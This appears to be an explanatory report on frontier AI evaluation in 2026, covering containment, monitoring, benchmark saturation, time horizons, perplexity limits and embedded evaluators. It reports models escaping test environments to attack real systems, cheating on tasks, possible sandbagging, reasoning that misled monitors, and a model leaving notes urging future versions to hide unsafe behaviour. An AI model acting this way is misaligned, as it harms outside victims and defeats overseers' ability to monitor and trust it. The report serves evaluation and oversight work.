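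In the case that was most serious for the victim, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they thought they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger clues that the internet was real, and the model continued its attack until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company should not have relied on the model's own account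 of what it believed. The same caution applies to research on evaluation awareness, much of which depends on what models write about their situation.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress had already complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April, went unnoticed for about three months.

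Other developers have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) refers to incidents at several frontier laboratories in which models escaped their safeguards and test environments. In a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the evaluators had deliberately let it access.

### Containing and watching the test

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It had restarted both internal and external ones by 31 August, under new rules. Every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards is now expected to:

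- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision
- confirm that each task has a solution
- tell the model what it may and may not do
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end any run that goes out of bounds

The rule about solutions would have removed many of the tasks that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It also makes difficult tests more work to build, because when no model has ever solved a task, the tester has to find out whether the task is broken or beyond current models.

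Anthropic wants the limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the barrier fails, but a claim would then be false, and the model may start to doubt everything else it has been told.

OpenAI has introduced stronger isolation for model-written code and other risky work, and added controls to keep higher-risk workloads off the internet. It has not said that all its training is now offline. These barriers can fail too. In September, according to Business Today, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

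That is better evidence for monitoring than OpenAI's replay of the July attack. In the replay, the new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack, so the replay was an easier test than a new attack would be.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use that involves tools. According to OpenAI, monitoring adds about 20% to the computation the watched model uses, so an evaluation that needs 1,000 hours of processor time would need about 200 more for the monitor. The figure varies a good deal between workloads. Monitoring also requires engineering work and delays research.

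Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its three main incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors should therefore assess a model's actions as well as its stated reasoning.

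One objection to heavy protection is that it can spoil the measurement. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. But if testers adopted the whole customer setup, they would be testing the safeguards instead of the model's capabilities. A closed environment is also less realistic, which may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

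These drawbacks are real, but most of the protections don't require testers to weaken the model. Testers can remove its refusals and give it excellent tools while still sealing the network, stating the limits and watching each run. Tests that need the live internet are harder to contain. Anthropic decides with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the limits. If they can't, the developer should accept a less realistic test and leave a larger safety margin.

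### What a valid result has to state

A success rate alone is no longer enough. Suppose a tester decides that a 30% success rate on a hacking task would be dangerous, then runs a model on the task 100 times. The model succeeds without cheating in 20 runs, fails in 60 and cheats in 15. The monitor stops the other five runs because the model went out of bounds.

| Treatment of the 20 doubtful runs | Success rate |
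|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% |
| Leave them out | 25% |
| Count them as successes | 40% |

If the tester reports only the first or second figure, the model looks safe. But the full range includes the danger level, so the test hasn't ruled out the ability. The tester should fix whatever allowed the cheating and repeat the doubtful runs. Until then, the developer should treat the model as if it may have reached the danger level.

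Testers should therefore report the number of cheating runs and the score under each way of treating them, and list separately the runs that the monitor stopped. They should also state how many transcripts they reviewed and whether people or AI systems read them. If AI systems did most of the reading, the testers can plant known examples of cheating and report how many the systems find.

To help readers judge whether the model held back, the testers should report how often it wrote that it was being tested and how they measured this. They should also say whether they trained the model on correct examples from the same test and, if so, how much its score changed. If they did neither, a low score could mean that the model was hiding its ability.

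The result should include a record of how the model was contained: who checked the test environment and when, what the model could reach, and whether a monitor that could stop it was running. A containment failure can invalidate the score even if no one outside the test is harmed, because a model with unnoticed internet access may have looked up the answers.

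## Keeping tests harder than the models

Even a well-contained test that a model takes honestly can be too easy. Once the strongest models get nearly everything right, which evaluators call saturation, the score no longer distinguishes them or shows how much further they could go. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A developer that has promised to keep testing therefore also has to keep building new tests.

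### How a test wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch launched it with 50 problems and replaced them in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and the best actual model scored 5%.

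SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, had two other faults. OpenAI found in a February 2026 audit that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 of the roughly 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. With about 82 faulty problems, a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%.

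Leaked answers raise a score and faulty items lower it, so the two can partly cancel out and leave a plausible score that is a poor measure of the model's ability. Faulty items are the greater worry in a safety test because they can make a model look less dangerous than it is, while leaked answers err in the safer direction. If scores level off at 84%, for example, a developer may conclude that its models have reached their limit when faulty items are holding the scores down.

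Once a model saturates a safety test, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the dangerous ability, but even a perfect score doesn't prove that anyone could cause harm with the model. Anthropic describes this as a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, and the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous and soon out of date.

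### Time horizons and their ceiling

When a harder test replaces a saturated one, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so evaluators lose the trend. METR's time horizon is meant to avoid this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take people.

METR first times skilled people on each task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 snippets of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then runs a model on every task several times and plots its success rate against the human time. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the points. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

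In a simple version of this curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h* ÷ *t*)^*k*, where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and *k* = 1, the model would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. It would fail half of all two-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two hours of work.

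The method has drawn serious criticism. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small, biased sample, and that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR has acknowledged these differences between its tasks and real ones. They matter for safety because a real cyberattack involves opponents, and mistakes can have serious consequences. The horizon is a better measure of how fast models are improving at self-contained tasks than of what a given model could do in the world. The trend may not be limited to software, since METR found broadly similar rates of improvement across nine benchmarks in fields such as science, mathematics and computer use.

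The method also needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model failed too few tasks to establish the upper end. For the next strong model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report in The Decoder. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

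With only five tasks, doubling a model's ability would change its expected result by less than one task. Under the simple curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on about 2.5 of five 16-hour tasks, and a model with twice that horizon on about 3.3. At horizons this long, how evaluators treat cheating can affect the result more than the model's ability does, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

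METR published a revised time horizon chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. The added tasks let METR measure more capable models, though some of the new task lengths are estimates of how long people would need.

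### How long a suite lasts

A developer can estimate when it will need a new set of tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours, its best model has a time horizon of 2 hours, and horizons double every four months. The horizon has to double three times to reach 16 hours, so the suite lasts a year. In general, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(longest task ÷ current horizon).

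If a replacement takes nine months to build, the horizon will double 2.25 times in that period. The developer therefore has to start building it when the horizon reaches 16 ÷ 2^2.25, or about 3.4 hours, which is only three months after the current suite came into use. The model still fails most of the long tasks then, so a new suite may look like a waste of money.

| Doubling time | Life of the suite | Start when the horizon reaches (six-month build) | Start when the horizon reaches (nine-month build) |
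|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 months | 3.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 5.7 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 196 days | 19 months | 8.4 hours | 6.1 hours |

With a doubling time of 89 days and a nine-month build, the developer should have begun building the replacement suite before its model reached a two-hour horizon, so it is already late on the day it first uses the old suite. The margin is smaller than the table shows, because measurements become imprecise before the horizon reaches the longest task. The replacement also has to be ready by the next scheduled test.

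The replacement suite has to be much harder than the old one. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours and keeps growing at the same pace, the suite needs 128-hour tasks, each more than three working weeks long, to last another year. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take 7,680 hours and cost about $1.15 million at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a recent study. The suite for the year after would need tasks eight times as long, or about half a year each, and nobody is likely to pay three people to complete the same one.

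### Ways to stay ahead

Longer tasks are still the most direct remedy, as long as evaluators can find people to do them. METR and Epoch AI have developed MirrorCode, which 4o4 AI describes as a project to test whether AI can complete coding tasks that take people weeks. But developers may soon have to estimate human times instead of measuring them, which would make any scale based on those times uncertain.

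Testers can deal with leaks by keeping questions private and renewing them regularly. Sarma and colleagues recommend question sets that are refreshed monthly, tests that a program generates anew for each run, and held-out test sets under strict access control. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra on recently published software flaws. But changing the tasks also changes the measurement. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. Testers should therefore run several of the same models on both the old and new sets to separate progress from changes in test difficulty.

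Open-ended problems have no top score. METR has used one called the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compares what a person and an AI agent achieve on the same budget, which covers wages, computing power and the cost of running the agent. The budget at which they do equally well is the model's "expenditure horizon". People spent roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

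This measure still works where a pass mark would fail, because it shows how much a model achieved. However, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The contest also covers only one problem, and further gains may become scarce for both people and models. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five difficult tasks, including a budget version of the speedrun and one that involved working with conceptual arguments. METR had ten business days of access to the model for all of this work.

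During months when no good test exists, a developer can forecast a new model's capabilities by fitting a trend to weaker models, which the old test can still measure, and extending it to the new one. Forecasts take little effort, but they fail when the pace of progress changes. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR's report on Anthropic in November put the company's progress at about twice its former rate. A forecast based on public models would also have been lower, since unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

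Models have so far been of limited help in writing new tests. METR asked several to design evaluations and had its researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. AI may do better at supporting tasks. When METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how much human effort had gone into the speedrun, its answer of about 16 hours per one-percent gain matched what two of the most active contributors said in interviews. The match is encouraging, but two rough estimates can agree and both be wrong.

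Evidence from real use avoids artificial tasks, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff put the gain from the newest internal model at around twelvefold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Real use is an even worse test for weapons or cyberattacks, because the clearest evidence arrives after the harm.

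Expert judgement is the last resort for work that no program can score. Experts can recognise a useful or original idea before anyone has proof. For example, the speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. A developer can reduce the problem of disagreement by having several experts grade the work independently, without knowing whether a person or a model produced it.

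No single remedy is enough, so a sensible developer would keep a private set of tasks that it can score automatically, add one or two open-ended problems with no maximum score, and use forecasts to decide when to start work on the next test suite. Its experts' time is best spent where automatic scores have stopped rising or reached the maximum.

### Arguing from safeguards instead

A developer may eventually have no test left that its model fails. It then can't claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so it has to assume the model has it and argue that its safeguards still make severe harm unlikely.

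In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its models' protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons, including classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. It did this as a precaution, without establishing that the models had crossed the relevant capability threshold. By February 2026, it had concluded that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation couldn't settle whether a model had passed them. In effect, Anthropic admits that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will decide the question. A promise to act once tests prove danger is therefore weak protection, because the proof may never come, and developers need a rule for what to do while they don't know whether a model is dangerous.

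Arguing that safeguards suffice takes different evidence from arguing that the model lacks a dangerous capability. To show that the model can't guide an amateur to a weapon, the developer gives it hard tasks and records its failures. To show that the safeguards suffice, the developer has to hire skilled people to get past them, measure how often they succeed and how soon anyone notices, and show that a thief couldn't simply copy the model. The argument for safeguards can also fail more suddenly, because a new jailbreak can defeat a filter that worked the day before, while a model's weights don't gain new knowledge overnight.

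Developers still need capability tests at this point, even if they put strong safeguards on everything, because the protection a model needs depends on what it can do. Filters that stop amateurs may not stop a government's specialists. Anthropic points to a RAND assessment that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer whose model calls for that level of security can't honestly argue either that the ability is absent or that its safeguards are adequate. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have to stop.

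Outside reviewers have found such arguments hard to accept even at lower levels. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material and didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR could say this without showing that the risk was high. When test results are no longer clear, the developer has the burden of proof and needs more than a confident judgement from its own staff to meet it.

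### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Some newer metrics measure the company or the training process rather than performance on set tasks. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

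This measure is closer to the feared outcome than any coding test, since it measures the actual work. It also rose early, while people still led most of the research. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the whole series, and outsiders can't easily check what counts as leading.

The share is also hard to convert into speed. If it measured working time, and the work Claude led took no time while everything else went at its old pace, a share of 26% would make research only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's best guess for October was that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly *assists* their research. The share leaves out much of that assistance, so it can't show on its own whether the company has reached its threshold for automated research, which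 concerns the pace of progress. The index will also eventually saturate, since no share can exceed 100%.

Anthropic and METR measured the pace of AI progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because its tests cover tasks whose answers are easy to check.

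### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on tasks: perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect score would be zero.

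OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores on a private set of the company's own code. The second column below converts them into the typical probability the model gave the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
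| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that benchmarks get replaced over time, but that how well a model predicts text has remained informative since GPT-2. He also argues that new abilities mostly emerge from progress on text prediction. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Such a limit would still apply if AI did most of the research, and it would account for better algorithms, which a limit on training computation would miss.

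The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose ninetyfold over the same period, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, and a limit on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that increase.

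Scores from different companies may not be comparable either, because developers cut text into tokens in different ways and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. A model that cuts the passage into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that cuts it into 200 scores 1.00, which looks as bad as GPT-3.5. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it could compare directly with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had access to the same test data. To make such comparisons, other developers would need a shared set of text that none of them had trained on.

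A better score also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the less accurate of two models can score better, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. One that is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80% would have a better (lower) score of 0.50. This objection applies less to Pachocki, who uses the measure to compare models' general progress over years, not to grade their answers.

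Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability near this floor, so evenly spaced limits would become steadily more permissive. He also acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. The correlation in the table could be partly due to everything about these models improving at once.

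The proposal leaves out the parts that would make it binding. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Citing Reuters, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI went a little further in its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman co-wrote, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The statement proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and focusing the first threshold on whether they can still monitor their models. It gives no figure for either the threshold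 or the monitoring.

Perplexity could still be useful before the industry agrees on anything. A developer can calculate it for each checkpoint with little compute, and an unexpected fall would be a good reason to run a full round of tests early. The developer would have to keep its other triggers for advances in reasoning and tools, and would still need biology and hacking tests to learn what the new model can do.

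## Who should do the testing

A developer that does all of this testing itself is judging whether its own product is safe to sell, often with a release date approaching. Outsiders don't have that problem, but they usually have less access to the model and less time with it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, though on very different terms.

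### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Everything, from the start of training | Knows the model best | None | Can test any checkpoint at once | None |
| Government institute | What the developer agrees to | Security and weapons knowledge that companies may lack | No product to sell, but subject to politics | Sometimes only days before a release | None under voluntary agreements |
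| Independent research group | What the developer agrees to | Deep in a few areas | Often takes no fee, but needs the developer's invitation | Days to months | None |
| Commercial firm | Set by contract | Varies, but it can hire quickly | The developer is usually the client | Set by contract | Only what the contract gives it |

The developer's own team is the obvious choice for frequent tests, because it has the weights and can ask the people who trained the model why a result looks odd. But its judgement may be biased, and it may miss things a newcomer would notice. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one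 that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

Government institutes, mainly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, can draw on national security expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both. By September 2025, CAISI had worked with OpenAI for more than a year to test its models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

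CAISI had also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on other websites.

UK AISI also plans to test models after release, when a model or the methods of using it change significantly. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement or offer very little under it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticizes government testing. The newsletter also reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would be CAISI's new director.

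Independent research groups include the non-profits METR and Transluce, as well as Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models. They can develop one kind of test over several years and apply it to several companies' models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could carry out without the developers' involvement because their weights are published. A group needs the developer's invitation to test a closed model, and the developer may attach conditions. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The test was not meant to establish whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

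Commercial firms can supply people and equipment that a small non-profit can't. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said the testers it had worked with included a security company, Pattern Labs, as well as METR, Apollo and the two government institutes. But a client who dislikes a commercial tester's findings can hire another firm next time.

Testing works best when developers, government institutes and independent groups share it. OpenAI supplements its own tests with outside ones, and for GPT-5 it arranged external assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. A developer can reasonably run routine tests itself, but it should bring in a government institute when a test requires secret knowledge and an independent group when the company's own reasoning needs checking.

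### How much access a tester needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines a degree of access to the model with an amount of information about it. The last column of the table is an inference from the methods available at each level.

| Level | What the tester gets | When it might be suitable | What the tester can conclude |
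|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers ("black-box" access) and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk | The model has an ability, or did not show it in these tests |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal workings ("grey-box") and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | How near the model came to succeeding, and what the developer's tests may have missed |
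| AL3 | Full access, including the means to fine-tune the model ("white-box"), and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Whether the ability is still missing after further training, and whether the developer's account is correct |

Black-box access can still be useful. It may include a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with the filters switched off, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. If the model completes an attack, the tester has shown that it can, but if it fails, the tester can't tell whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). The best remedy for sandbagging is to train the model on correct answers, which requires AL3 or a developer willing to do the training for the tester.

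Grey-box access may let a tester see the probability the model gave to each possible answer. If a model gives the right answer to a dangerous question 3% of the time, a tester who can only ask the question ten times will probably never see that answer. With access to the probabilities, the tester will see the 3% directly and can check whether it rises with the next model.

Information about the tests can matter as much as access to the model, because an outsider can't interpret a company's score without knowing how the company obtained it.

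Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders this much access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with grey-box access could work out parts of a model's design, and that one who can fine-tune the model could learn how to defeat its safeguards. Testers who work with several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. The paper's remedies come from other industries and include temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, and logs of everything a visitor opens. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the two researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. Such precautions take up staff time, but they seem a better way to limit leaks than weakening the test.

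The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate in practice. It mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. A signatory could therefore argue that black-box access is enough, even for a model much stronger than its predecessor.

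### What a short deadline does to a result

Time is the third part of access. Some outside testers get no time before release, and others get more than 20 business days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A few extra days can make a large difference because every test begins with preparation. Suppose a team needs three days to connect the model to its tools and fix faults, and can then attempt five long cyberattacks a day. The table shows what the team can rule out if every attempt fails.

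| Business days with the model | Attempts | Highest true success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26% |
| 10 | 35 | 8% |
| 20 | 85 | 3.5% |

The second week reduces the limit by more than two thirds. The table also leaves out the time needed to read the transcripts, improve the scaffold and repeat suspicious runs, and rushed teams often save time on these steps.

Rushed testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's view that higher scores were possible "with more elicitation effort". Rushed testing can also make a model look more capable than it is, because testers may not have time to rerun a surprising success and discover that it was a fluke or a cheat.

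A developer that can't delay a release can at least let testers start earlier. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. If the team in the example had prepared on an earlier checkpoint, it could have made 25 attempts in the same five days, and the limit would have fallen from 26% to 11%.

### The case for working inside the company

In a post in its *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Apollo wants outsiders to assess the whole training run, including earlier checkpoints, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

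By the end of training, a model may have learned to behave well whenever it suspects a test. An assessor who can examine earlier stages of training may find unsafe behaviour from before the model learned to hide it. For example, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

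The argument is strongest for a model's inclinations. An outsider with enough access and time can measure hacking ability quite well by testing the finished model. But those tests can't show how staff used the model months earlier, what permissions they gave it, or whether anyone followed up an alarming result.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its staff, systems and unreleased models. On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which models had broken out of their test environments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access that day. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* describes the evaluators' proposed tasks as checking that companies keep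 their safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing alignment.

The pledges left the terms open. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five:

- independence: evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings
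- variety: each developer hosts several organisations and lets them publish their disagreements
- openness: evaluators publish their findings and terms, can speak directly to the company's board, and accept only narrow redactions with a time limit
- protection: the developer can't punish an unflattering result with a lawsuit or the loss of funding
- access: evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, and can talk to staff one to one

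GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September. The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. The assessments would first cover how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Yearly reports would be too infrequent, because abilities that double every four months grow eightfold in a year.

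The forum had already written a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess their subject. The forum lists METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, among the first to adopt the standard. An evaluator can therefore state its working conditions in a common form without waiting for a law or an agreement among developers.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

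Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

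A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, so Accenture did not yet have that access.

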